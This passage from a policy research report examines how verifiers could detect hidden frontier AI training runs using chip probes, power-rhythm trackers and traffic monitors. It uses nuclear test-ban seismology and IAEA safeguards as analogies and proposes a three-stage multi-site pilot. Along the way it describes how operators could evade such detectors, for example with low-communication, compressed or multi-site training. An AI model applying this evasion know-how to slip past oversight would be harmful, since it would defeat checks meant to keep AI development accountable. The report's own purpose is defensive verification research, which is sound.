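- **Mechanism:** the same process produces the signal in the tested and untested cases.
- **Range:** the new case lies within the tested range, or a law that researchers have tested connects the two.
- **Control:** the opponent cannot choose the conditions.

The mechanism is hard to check in a case nobody has studied. Howick and Aronson, writing about medical evidence, cite this problem, which the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that a drug will work in people as it does in mice, researchers must know that the relevant biology is the same in both. But if they already knew that much about people, they would have little need for the mouse study. A verifier has the same difficulty with frontier training because companies keep the details private.

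Steel's solution is to compare the two cases only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. For a frontier run, it might be enough for a verifier to know how long a training step takes, how much of each exchange overlaps with calculation, and how many chips share a weight update. The verifier would not need the run's full design, and a cooperative company could measure these things on a real run without revealing its model or data.

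Howick and Aronson also warn that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, may not apply outside the laboratory, and can mislead because mechanisms sometimes behave paradoxically. Pérez-González and Iranzo, two philosophers of science, think such knowledge is more trustworthy as a reason to doubt that a result will carry over than as proof that it will. On that view, the argument that every replica must still compute gradients is a good reason to test chip-level detectors on low-communication runs, but it cannot replace the test.

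A law can sometimes replace a full-scale test. For example, the combined power swing of replicas with independent timing grows with the square root of their number. A pilot could measure the swing with 4, 16 and 64 servers, then test the prediction that the swing with 256 would be twice the swing with 64. If the prediction held, an estimate for 1,000 servers would have some support. An estimate for 12,500 would still be risky, because that many servers might not stay independent.

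Control is the hardest condition to meet. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of doctors using cholesterol as a stand-in for heart disease. Drug companies can then look for ways to lower cholesterol directly, which may change the relationships that made it a good predictor. A detection signature is likewise a stand-in for training, and an operator who knows the signature has a reason to change it directly.

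The average over a mix of runs is the wrong measure when the operator is hostile, because an operator who can choose how much a run drifts will choose the 23 per cent case every time. The verifier can remove that choice, for instance with a physical cap on traffic. Alternatively, those running the pilot can have a red team choose the conditions, then report the detector's worst result. The test would then cover only operators with no more skill, budget and time than the red team, and a government could have more of all three.

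### What repeated success proves

Kimpson's detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in its main test. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) offers surgeons a simple rule for interpreting a similarly perfect record. If they have seen no disasters in n operations, they should assume that the true risk could be as high as 3/n.

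The rule follows from a short calculation. If each trial independently has a probability p of a miss, the probability of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that would make a perfect record only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good for more than about 30 trials. For 188 trials, the limit is 3/188, or about 1.6 per cent. If the true miss rate were any higher, a perfect record would have had less than a 1-in-20 chance.

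That is a strong result for episodes like the ones Kimpson recorded. An encyclopedia entry, *Rule of three (statistics)*, uses the example of 300 parachutes that all open. The test shows that fewer than 1 in 100 will fail, but only among parachutes "with the same characteristics". The limit for a detector likewise depends on what counts as a trial:

| What the verifier wants to know | Relevant trials | Upper limit on the miss rate |
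|---|---|---|
| How often the detector misses episodes like those tested | 188 | 1.6% |
| How often it misses one particular disguise, if the episodes covered ten equally | About 19 | 15% |
| On what share of H200 GPUs it would fail | 1 | 95% |
| How often it misses low-communication or multi-site runs | 0 | 100% |

The ten disguises are only an illustration, but the last two rows follow from the design of the trial, which used one GPU and no distributed runs. With n = 0, the formula places no limit on p. Another thousand episodes on the same GPU would lower the top row to about 0.25 per cent but leave the bottom row at 100 per cent. Episodes on one chip may also succeed or fail together, in which case 188 episodes provide less evidence than 188 independent trials.

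The difference between rows matters because a training run lasts for weeks. A detector that misses 10 per cent of samples at random will still catch almost any long run, because it samples the run thousands of times. A detector that cannot recognise 10 per cent of layouts will miss every run that uses only those layouts, however many samples it takes. Both could be described as having a "90 per cent detection rate", but an operator who discovered which layouts the second detector misses would use only those.

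### Laboratory, relevant and operational environments

Engineers often summarise how far a technology has come with a technology readiness level from 1 to 9. According to GAO's *Technology Readiness Levels*, guidance from the US Congress's audit office, level 1 is preliminary research on a basic idea, laboratory demonstrations come at around level 4, and level 9 is a product that works in its intended setting. The scale is useful here because the middle levels depend on where engineers ran the test. The table uses the US Department of Defense (2010) definitions, with illustrations for a training detector:

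| Level | Definition | What a training detector might have done |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory environment | A probe and classifier work on a few chips on a bench |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | The same parts work together in a realistic imitation of a data centre |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | A complete prototype does so |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment | A nearly final version works in a data centre during normal business |
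| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | The version that inspectors will use passes |
| 9 | The finished system succeeds in real missions | Inspectors have used it successfully under an agreement |

A laboratory environment only needs to let the parts function. A relevant environment has to reproduce the features that could make the technology fail. Under the descriptions reprinted by the National Academies, it can be a high-fidelity laboratory or a simulation of operating conditions. An operational environment is the real setting, with its faults, interruptions and ordinary users.

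According to the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook*, US law requires an official to certify that the technology in a major weapons programme has worked in a relevant environment before the programme can pass Milestone B, the decision to begin full development. Under one published description of level 5, in *Technology readiness level*, assessors should ask how the relevant environment differs from the expected operational one. A verification pilot's report could include the same comparison.

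A readiness level means little unless it is tied to a specific use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-server trial might count as a relevant environment for detecting simple training on a few servers, but it is a laboratory test for detecting a frontier run that uses staggered, compressed exchanges between regions. If Lucid Computing's European pilot succeeds on real workloads, it could reach level 6 or 7 for checking jobs on a small declared site, but its level for multi-site training would remain much lower.

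None of the scale's nine definitions includes an opponent, so a detector could qualify for level 9 after working for years at honest companies and still fail against an operator who tried to fool it. A detector's level can also become outdated when developers change their training methods.

### Nuclear tests and the limits of a few explosions

Governments faced the same extrapolation problem when they tried to ban nuclear tests. On 19 September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton bomb, deep under the Nevada desert. It was the first nuclear explosion whose radioactive products all stayed underground, so distant observers could detect it only by its seismic waves.

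Experts from East and West met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to decide whether a test ban could be monitored. Their only example of a contained underground nuclear explosion was the Rainier test. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, write that the Soviet delegates thought theory and data from TNT explosions could make up for the lack of other tests, while the Americans considered the Rainier data too inconsistent to extrapolate from. The conference nevertheless agreed on a system of 160 to 170 land stations. Its designers expected it to identify 90 per cent of events the size of a 5-kiloton explosion or larger.

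The system was supposed to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should rise first at every station, while an earthquake should make it fall first at some of them. In practice, background noise often hid the first movement, and the method was very unreliable.

In October 1958 the United States ran another test series, Hardtack II. American officials concluded that the Geneva system's limit was closer to 20 kilotons than 5. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, compared with 20 to 100 the conference had expected.

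Officials had some reason to prefer the new figures. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, a scientific adviser describes the Hardtack II data as considerably more reliable than Rainier's. But only two of the eight underground explosions produced enough data to assess the system. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* cautions that the estimates had "all the limitations of that small sample" of test conditions.

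The revised estimate turned out to be much too pessimistic. Romney expected 100 to 500 of the ambiguous earthquakes to occur in the Soviet Union and China each year. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. One source of error was the formula that converted an explosion's energy, or yield, into seismic magnitude. Richards and Zavales give three versions, with the yield Y in kilotons:

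| Relation | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| Used by Romney around 1960: m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | About 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, as measured by 1981: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | About 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site, as measured by 1992: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | About 2.5 kilotons |

All three formulas have the same form, but the numbers in them depend on the local rock. In 1960 both sides were willing to consider banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The Americans took this to mean about 20 kilotons, but it would have limited tests at the Soviet site to an eighth of that. Gnome, a 3-kiloton explosion in New Mexico salt in December 1961, was an early sign of the problem. Researchers expected salt to weaken the signal, but Gnome produced significantly larger signals than a 5-kiloton test in Nevada had. They also calculated its depth as 130 km, when it was about 350 metres, and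 an event that deep would have been taken for an earthquake.

### The big hole

These errors arose even though nobody was trying to hide anything. In 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how someone could hide a bomb test. If the bomb goes off inside a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock springs back instead of deforming permanently. Latter calculated that this could make the seismic signal up to 300 times weaker.

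The physicist Hans Bethe, who helped present the theory to the Soviet delegation, recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned". Soviet officials asked why a country serious about an agreement would invent ways to evade it. Their scientists later accepted the theory but pointed out that nobody had shown it would work in practice.

The Panel on Seismic Improvement had left concealment out of its main estimates. According to Richards and Zavales, though, it thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely than Latter's figure. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 supported the theory but suggested a factor below 300. No one tested the theory with a nuclear explosion until December 1966, when American engineers set off the 0.38-kiloton Sterling explosion in a cavity that an earlier bomb had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have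 been in solid salt.

Sterling therefore showed that muffling works and that both estimates had been far from correct. But it tested a small bomb in salt, and a larger test would need a larger cavity, which would have to be dug in secret. Richards and Zavales judge that the method is much less practical than people feared in 1963.

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, without the Geneva network, largely by using another signal: surface waves. When an earthquake and an explosion send similar waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are, on average, more than six times as large. This discovery came too late for the 1963 treaty, which left out underground tests, and countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades. Governments can lose an agreement they could have monitored if they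 have too little confidence in a verification method, as well as miss a violator if they have too much.

The comparison with AI training fails in several ways. A bomb maker can choose the rock and dig a cavity but can't change how rock carries waves, whereas AI developers can change how training works. In less than three years, they went from the first DiLoCo experiments to training a 72-billion-weight model over the internet. Seismologists also had thousands of natural earthquakes to learn from and, from the 1960s, about 125 standard stations around the world to record them, while AI companies keep the power and traffic records of their data centres private. A seismic station can detect a test in another country, but installing a current probe or network tap requires the operator's permission.

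Other differences favour the AI verifier. A training run lasts weeks or months, which gives many chances to detect it, and a pilot can legally carry out the activity it is meant to detect. A red team can also try a new way of scheduling updates in a day, whereas the Americans planned a year of work and $3.2 million for one small test cavity, and by 1965 had spent more than that without starting to build it.

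### Safeguards that looked in the wrong place

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Until 1991, its inspectors mostly measured declared material at declared facilities and compared their measurements with the records. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress, explains that the agency did not check whether a country's declaration was complete. Inspectors usually could not enter an undeclared building next door to one they visited regularly.

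Iraq passed these inspections throughout the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, parts of which stood beside the civilian facilities that inspectors visited. After the Gulf War, the United Nations gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in the country. In their first eight visits, inspectors took 464 samples of non-nuclear materials, including dust wiped from equipment, soil, plants and water. Some samples contained uranium with so little of the isotope uranium-235 that only electromagnetic or laser separation could have produced it.

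Experts were slow to believe this. They doubted that Iraq had mastered laser separation, and they could hardly imagine anyone using electromagnetic separation because it was so old and wasted so much energy. After three inspections, Iraq admitted that it had used the electromagnetic method. A verifier who assumes that a violator will train a model efficiently could make the same mistake, since low-communication training may also appeal to someone who cares more about secrecy than cost.

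The IAEA's *Arms Control & Verification* (1997) reprints a historian's judgment that the first breach of a safeguards agreement involved secret plants, not cheating on declared material. The accounting methods may have worked as intended, but the agency's clean inspections, however many there were, had not tested whether it could detect undeclared plants. In the terms used for AI, years of evidence for claim A (that declared sites run only declared work) did not bear on claim C (that no forbidden work is happening anywhere).

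The IAEA responded in 1993 with Programme 93+2, which included trials of environmental sampling in 11 countries. The trials covered a wide range of facilities, including reactors, enrichment plants and research centres. In Sweden, analysts detected traces of reactor operation up to 20 km away. In Australia, wipes from a building still showed signs of uranium enrichment 14 years after the equipment was removed.

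The most informative results were accidental. In Australia, analysts found uranium more depleted than anything in the declaration and traced it to early tests that the inspectors hadn't known about. At an enrichment plant in Tennessee, analysts found plutonium that had arrived years earlier in recycled uranium. The Office of Technology Assessment says that if the trials had only confirmed known activities at known sites, they would have provided little evidence about the chances of discovering secret ones.

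There were also failures. The sea off Japan diluted the traces too much for clear results. Caesium in Hungary could have come from a local reactor or the Chernobyl accident. One particle of highly enriched uranium matched nothing at the site where inspectors found it, and a visitor may have carried it in.

The agency then expanded its powers in stages. In 1995 its board approved sampling at places inspectors could already visit, which was close to what the trials had covered. In 1997 it adopted a model agreement giving inspectors access to many more locations. Searching a whole country remained much harder. The Washington Institute, a think tank, estimates that sampling can detect a small enrichment plant from at most about 30 km away, so it could cover only a small part of a country the size of Iran.

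Programme 93+2 is a useful model for an AI pilot because inspectors tried one method at many kinds of site and found things they did not expect. But the countries involved were cooperating, so the trials mainly measured the method's sensitivity and showed little about how well it would withstand concealment. North Korea was a better test of that in 1992. Laboratory analysis showed that the government had understated how much plutonium it had separated, so the method also worked in an uncooperative state, at least for material that inspectors could sample.

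AI training has no equivalent of that plutonium. Enrichment and reprocessing scatter particles that can last for years, and their isotopes reveal how they were made. A GPU that trained a forbidden model last month is physically much like one that answered users' questions, and an operator can delete the logs. Inspectors who arrive late could look for saved weights or compare chip purchases with declared work, but they couldn't swab a server to find out what it had computed. Instruments already in place have to record detection signatures while the training is happening.

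## Which readiness claims require a multi-site test

Researchers have so far tried training detectors on single chips, single servers, two linked servers and simulated facilities. Whether a detector also needs a trial across several sites depends on what someone wants to claim for it. The argument that it does has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A claim that a method detects frontier training covers every way in which the operator could carry out frontier training.
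2. Those ways include multi-site training and low-communication training.
3. Some of the signals in the trials change when an operator trains in these ways.
4. Nobody can predict the change accurately enough from single-site data.
5. The claim therefore needs a multi-site test.

The training methods that a readiness claim covers depend on the opponent. For a cooperative company, the claim covers the methods the company uses, but for a rival state it covers any method the state could adopt after learning how the detector works.

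Multi-site training clearly belongs on the list, because Meta already trains across buildings and Microsoft has linked distant sites to train across them. Low-communication training is less certain to belong, since nobody is known to have used it for a frontier model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules through chips, calls the assumption that frontier training happens in centralised, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". Developers also have commercial reasons to change how they train. Douillard reports that Google DeepMind's run across four US regions was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation.

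How accurate a prediction must be depends on the margin between the signal and the alarm threshold. If a signal is a thousand times stronger than the threshold, a prediction that is wrong by a factor of ten still correctly predicts an alarm. Traffic between servers has no such margin, because it could be far above or far below the proposed limit depending on how much the operator compresses the updates.

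The argument also treats adopting low-communication training and spreading training across sites as one change. An operator can use low-communication training inside a single building, so researchers can test its effect on many signals with one cluster. They need a second site only if the result depends on something that differs between sites, or on evidence that instruments at one site can't collect. The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong for some signals.

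### The weakest premise for each signal

| Signal | Weakest premise | Test that would address the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Current and activity of individual chips | 3: every replica still calculates gradients and updates its weights | Low-communication training on one cluster |
| Energy use compared with declared work | 3: a calculation takes about the same energy however often replicas exchange updates | Single-site tests on each type of chip |
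| Power rhythm of a facility | 4: the number of chips that pause together largely determines the size of the swing | Measurements at real buildings, with replicas of several sizes |
| Traffic between servers | 4: simple arithmetic gives the average traffic for any schedule | Experiments on how far an operator can cut traffic before the model suffers |
| Traffic leaving a site | 2: frontier developers are not known to use exchanges small enough to disappear among other traffic | Two sites whose link also carries ordinary traffic |
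| Matching activity at two sites | None is clearly weak, because single-site data contain no pairs of sites | Connected and unconnected jobs at two sites |

The argument for a multi-site test is weakest for measurements on individual chips. Such a test would mostly repeat what a low-communication test on one cluster could show, unless the other sites used different chips.

The arithmetic for a facility's power rhythm accounts for the chips but not the building around them. Kimpson and colleagues simulated power equipment that happened to suppress fluctuations near the pace of training. When it removed 90 to 100 per cent of the signal at 1.0 to 1.2 cycles a second, their tracker's detection rate fell to between 45 and 63 per cent. With a meter that averaged readings over a full second instead of half a second, the tracker detected only about a third of the runs. The same job could therefore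 be easy to detect in one building and hard in another. A verifier would have to check the power equipment at each site, even if the sites never exchanged data.

The main uncertainty about traffic between servers is whether a dangerous training run could work with substantially less of it than Sarbakysh and Moskvin's DiLoCo test produced. They list this as an open question. A second data centre wouldn't help to answer it, because the uncertainty is about training rather than distance. Answering it requires training larger models with fewer and smaller exchanges and measuring how good they are.

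The argument for a multi-site test is strongest for evidence that two sites are working together. No amount of data from one building can show how often a verifier would miss a connection between two buildings or report one that didn't exist.

### What each claim about compliance needs

Claim A is about one declared site, claim B is about all the declared sites together, and claim C is about every site anywhere. Claim B appears twice in the table because it is much easier to check when an agreement permits no training.

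| Claim | Is a single-site pilot enough? | What else needs testing | What no signature test could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, for sites with similar chips, workloads and power equipment | Low-communication jobs, new disguises, and permitted work recorded on several days | Whether the site has chips or rooms that the operator left off its declaration |
| B, if the agreement permits only inference | Mostly, if the method works at every type of declared site | Replicas small enough to fit inside one server or one capped group of chips | Whether every site's declaration is complete |
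| B, if the agreement permits some training | No | Whether the verifier can tell one shared run from several separate jobs | Whether one site continued a model that another had begun, if the weights travelled outside the monitored links |
| C | No | Chip accounting, inspections and intelligence | Whether undeclared chips exist, and where they are |

The third row contains the main case for a multi-site test. Detectors at each site would correctly report training, but the agreement allows training, so the reports wouldn't reveal a breach. The verifier would need energy measurements to tell which job a power rhythm belongs to and how large that job is. Kimpson and colleagues consider such measurements a weak limit on a dishonest operator.

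The verifier could look for the connection in the traffic leaving each site, for example at the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose. A single-site pilot could show that the gateway records traffic correctly, but not that a verifier would recognise an exchange of updates mixed in with backups, model transfers and users' requests.

A multi-site test would do little for claim C, which also concerns places with no instruments.

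### Narrower claims and simpler pilots

A developer could avoid the need for a multi-site test by claiming less. For example, the evidence supports the claim that a probe on one H200 can distinguish training from inference with 97 per cent accuracy, for language models of 4 to 21 billion weights whose owner isn't disguising the work. Kimpson and colleagues likewise limit their claim to synchronised training whose rhythm falls within the range they searched.

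Narrow readiness claims are often appropriate, but an agreement that relies on them has to work within the same limits. Suppose a detector works only on training at a single site, so the negotiators ban undeclared exchanges between sites. Any method for checking that ban needs its own multi-site test. A single-site detector leaves a smaller gap under an inference-only agreement, because the verifier can act on any sign of training without knowing what other sites are doing.

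Another objection is that early pilots should be cheap and simple. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that an engineering team could deploy basic monitoring software in a couple of person-weeks, and describe their own protocol as a low-cost first version. Amodo expects verification to develop step by step, with methods becoming more robust and more precise. A reply in the online discussion of Cankaya's system overview recommends verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

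This is sensible advice about what to build first, and it conflicts with the argument only if someone treats an early pilot as proof that a method is ready to rely on. A simple pilot can also include a low-communication run, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin showed with two servers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests starting with development and pilots, followed by attacks by world-class red teams, and then manufacture and adoption. This order would save the time of organisations that are hard to book, such as intelligence agencies. A multi-site test fits best before manufacture, because it may reveal that the taps or meters need to be moved, which would be much more expensive once they were installed in thousands of buildings.

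### Can a slowed network replace distance?

Distance adds delay and usually reduces bandwidth, and software can imitate both on a single cluster. *GeoMesh* (2026), a study of training across regions, used the following method:

1. The researchers measured the bandwidth between pairs of Microsoft's cloud regions. Between western Europe and eastern Norway, for example, it was 940 megabits a second.
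2. They assigned each worker in a GPU cluster to one of the regions.
3. Traffic-control software on each worker capped the data it could send to every other worker at the measured rate. The cap could differ in the two directions.
4. Before each experiment, they measured the slowed links to check that the caps were working.

Sending an uncompressed update of an 8-billion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, would take about 136 seconds at 940 megabits a second. Researchers could therefore study a slow exchange in detail without renting a second data centre.

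There is good evidence that emulating network delay works for tests of data movement. *End-to-End Data Movement* (2025) compares a testbed that added artificial delays of 10, 50 and 100 milliseconds to a working 100-gigabit link with a delay of about 74 milliseconds. The speeds were very similar. The developers used emulation partly because a research network with real links required a formal application, which slowed their work.

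*WANSpec* (2026) gives more qualified support. It simulates a system that divides inference between distant machines, then tests the real system across three Amazon cloud regions with round trips of about 10, 15 and 70 milliseconds. The real system mostly behaved as expected, but over the longer distances some results were far outside the usual range, possibly because of unexpected spikes in delay.

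Artificial delays may be more regular than those on a real network. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) describes a test that paused each message for a fixed time. This made the results repeatable but left out random variation and the way senders start slowly and then speed up. The researchers also tried software that held messages in a queue, and they recommend reporting results from both methods.

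Competing traffic is harder to imitate. *CellTwin* (2026) compares a live 5G network with an emulator that replays recorded network conditions. When a video service shared the emulated connection with one aggressive data transfer, the service greatly overestimated the available capacity. The live network behaved quite differently because each program's traffic affected how much capacity the other received. This would be less of a problem on a private fibre link between two data centres than on a phone network, but updates sent over shared links could be similarly affected.

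*ScaleAcross* (2026), a design study of networks for multi-site training, explains that emulation is useful because real deployments are expensive and hard to control. It adds that general-purpose emulators were not designed for AI training across regions, in which many chips exchange data at once.

Most of these studies measured speed, but a verifier cares about detection. An emulated link should be good enough to test whether a chip's electrical current still reveals training when replicas rarely exchange updates, but it is a poor way to test whether a verifier can match activity at two sites. The halves of one cluster share a building, and perhaps a power supply and a cooling system, so their readings could rise and fall together even if their work was unrelated. Artificial delays would also preserve the timing of exchanges more exactly than a real link would. Both effects could make the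 verifier look better at linking sites than it is.

Adding physical delay is an intermediate option. Meta's spools of fibre reproduce the travel time of light exactly, but both groups of chips remain in the same place.

### How quickly would the results go out of date?

A test of today's methods may be of little use for judging those of 2028. Rahman cites an estimate that pre-training algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and assumes that a strict treaty, by restricting this kind of research, would slow the improvement to 50 per cent a year. If that is roughly right, test results would become outdated fastest before an agreement starts, when governments are deciding whether to trust them.

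The test's results could stay useful for longer if researchers recorded the conditions under which detection failed, as well as the names of the algorithms they tried. Suppose a traffic monitor worked until compression exceeded 50-fold. If a developer later published a method with 200-fold compression, the verifier would know that the method was outside the range where the monitor had been shown to work.

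Researchers can also estimate how well a detector will work on methods nobody has invented yet. Rahman and Tajdari withheld one family of disguises at a time while building their classifier, then tested it on that family. A multi-site test could do the same with training methods. For example, researchers might tune a detector on ordinary training and basic DiLoCo, then test it on a run with compressed, staggered exchanges. This would still underestimate how hard a truly new method would be to detect, because the known methods share many ideas.

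Any readiness claim should therefore have an expiry date. The test equipment should stay available for new trials, because repeating a test after training methods change would cost much less than building one from scratch.

### A test in three stages

No published source sets out a complete multi-site test of training detection. The design below is a proposal based mainly on limitations that researchers have acknowledged in their own trials.

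| Stage | Set-up | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One cluster, split into two groups by an emulated slow link | Do the detectors still work when replicas rarely exchange updates? |
| 2 | Two data centres with separate power supplies and other traffic on the link | Can the verifier tell one shared run from two separate runs? |
| 3 | Several sites with different owners and chips | Can the verifier still do so when no single owner has all the records? |

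**Stage 1** would need perhaps eight servers with modern GPUs and fast internal connections. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put representative hardware at the top of their list of next steps, and Kimpson and colleagues are planning a study with measurements from several real GPUs. The team would train the same model in three ways:

- with exchanges at every step over the normal network;
- with exchanges at every step over the slow link;
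- with exchanges after many steps over the slow link.

Comparing the first two results would show how the slow link affects each signal, and comparing the last two would show the effect of infrequent exchange. Without the middle run, the team couldn't separate the two effects.

The probes don't need to be expensive. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their readings from about 10 million a second to 38,000, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 per cent.

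If a detector failed at this stage, its developers would have to improve it or narrow their claim before anyone paid for a second site. If it succeeded, they would have reason to continue but could not yet support claims about linking sites.

**Stage 2** would use two real sites, with different power equipment if possible. In some runs, the sites would train one model together. In others, they would train separate models with the same software, settings and timetable, and exchange only unrelated data. Two independent jobs may look alike simply because they run the same program, so this matched comparison is essential.

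The verifier could also test for a connection by asking one site to slow down briefly. In a run that synchronises at every step, the other site would have to wait, and its power rhythm would slow too. In an asynchronous run, it might carry on almost normally. Google DeepMind's engineers disabled whole groups of chips during Decoupled DiLoCo runs, and the remaining groups continued to train. A response at the other site would therefore be good evidence of a connection, but the sites could still be connected if there were no response.

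**Stage 3** would add the institutional problems. Three cloud firms might each supply a site with a different generation of chips. The verifier would try to find the shared run twice, once with each firm's records kept separate and once with the records combined. Comparing the results would show how much information-sharing helps, which matters because Kryś and colleagues expect split runs to be hard to detect without it.

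Rahman and Tajdari test a classifier on a GPU model that was left out of its training data, and a pilot could test its detectors on new sites in the same way. The team would tune the detectors at all sites but one, test them at the remaining site, and repeat this with each site left out in turn. At least one site could also hold chips belonging to several owners. Kryś and colleagues treat that arrangement as hypothetical, but testing it would show whether instruments at a building's boundary can tell the owners' work apart.

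### What to vary

| Condition | Values to try | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Inner steps between exchanges | 1, 30, 100 and 500 | How often updates leave a replica |
| Compression | None, 4-fold and about 150-fold | The size of each update |
| Replica size | One server, several servers and a whole site | How many chips pause together, and which cables carry gradients |
| Type of exchange | All at once, in staggered fragments, and without waiting for slow replicas | Bursts of traffic, pauses in power use, and timing between sites |
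| Share of permitted work | 10, 50 and 80 per cent of the site's load | How much other activity surrounds the hidden run |

Trying every combination would take 324 tests, or about two weeks of continuous running if each test takes an hour. Some combinations matter little, so the team could start with the extremes and let a red team choose the rest. Tests of replicas that fill a whole site would have to wait for stage 2.

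The last row deserves a real test because the existing evidence, though encouraging, comes from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker detected every run even when training made up only 20 per cent of the load, but real permitted work may fluctuate in ways that their model of inference does not.

In asynchronous runs, the number of inner steps is not fixed. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* explains that fast and slow replicas will have completed different numbers of steps by the end of training. The team should therefore record what each replica did as well as the intended schedule.

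### What to record

**Misses** need to be counted separately for each condition, because an average over all 324 combinations could hide complete failure in the few that an operator would choose. If 60 independent runs under one condition produced no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate for that condition would be about 5 per cent.

Measuring the rate of **false alarms** takes many hours of permitted work. Kimpson's detector raised none during declared text generation, but the test included less than half an hour of it, so the true rate could still have been as high as 6.3 an hour. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no more than one a day, the team would have to watch for three days without a false alarm. If the agreement permits some training, those days have to include it.

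Counting alarms isn't enough to judge a detector, because one alarm can last for hours. Kimpson also reports the share of time the detector spends in alarm. One faulty version was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the GPU was idle, and its alarm was already on at the start of 164 of the 188 hidden training episodes. If those episodes counted as detections, this useless detector would appear to catch most of the hidden training.

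**Time to detection** varies with the signal. A chip's current may reveal training within seconds, but a traffic monitor can't detect an exchange until it happens. In basic DiLoCo, with 500 inner steps of ten seconds each, the first exchange comes after 83 minutes. The team should also record how much of the training was complete when the alarm came, because a six-hour delay matters little in a three-month run but could be too long in a short reinforcement-learning run.

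A verifier trying to **link sites** can miss a real connection or report a false one. False connections multiply quickly as sites are added, because the verifier has to compare every site with every other. Epoch AI had mapped 86 large AI sites by September 2026, which make 3,655 pairs. If the verifier wrongly linked 1 per cent of unconnected pairs, inspectors would have about 37 false leads. A pilot with two sites has only one pair to compare, so it could easily miss this problem.

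### Blind runs of known training

The test also needs positive controls, which are training runs that the organisers carry out to check that the detectors respond. Without them, nobody can tell whether a detector finds nothing because the site's operators are honest or because the detector has stopped working.

Kimpson demonstrated the danger with one version of the detector that was trained only on recordings of text generation, but whose alarm threshold was also based on recordings of an idle GPU. The idle recordings differed so much from those of text generation that they pushed the threshold far too high. The detector then missed all 188 hidden training episodes, and it raised no false alarms that might have exposed the fault. A simple control test on undisguised training would have revealed the problem, because this version flagged only 0.17 per cent of such training, compared with 100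 per cent for the working version.

Undisguised training is too easy to detect to be the only control. After Kimpson tampered with the recordings used to set the detection threshold, the detector still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training but missed a run that shared the chip with inference. Controls therefore have to resemble the hidden training the verifier is worried about. In a multi-site test, they should include low-communication runs that make up a small share of each site's load.

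An independent team should choose when and where to run the controls, and keep the schedule secret from the people operating the detectors. Some days should have no controls. The detector's developers should fix its settings before the test begins. Kimpson measured the detection rates for some kinds of hidden training before scoring the separate day of test recordings, and notes that those rates are not from held-out data.

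Another useful control is a program that does all the calculations of training but discards every update. Kimpson's detector flagged such a program too, although no model was improving. Running one would show whether inspectors can establish, after an alarm, what the chips did or only that they did something undeclared.

### Where decentralised training belongs

Decentralised training belongs in a multi-site pilot only if some of the machines taking part are under monitoring.

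A declared data centre could contribute a few servers to an outside training run. The site's detectors could register training on those servers, and a gateway could record updates leaving the building. The organisers could add this case to stage 3 by connecting one monitored server to a small public run. The test would show whether the verifier could find that server, but not whether it could find the run's other members.

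If none of the machines is at a declared site, the pilot's instruments have nothing to measure. The remaining option is to look for updates on the public internet, which Rahman considers unpromising because most internet traffic is encrypted and operators can disguise small exchanges by varying their timing. Rahman says more research is needed to determine whether such detection is feasible, but thinks evaders have the advantage.

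Decentralised training is therefore mainly a matter for chip accounting. If the unmonitored chips could not together exceed the agreement's limit in a realistic time, a pilot at declared sites would cover most of the risk. If they could, claim C would remain open even with perfect results from all three stages, and the next trial should count chips.
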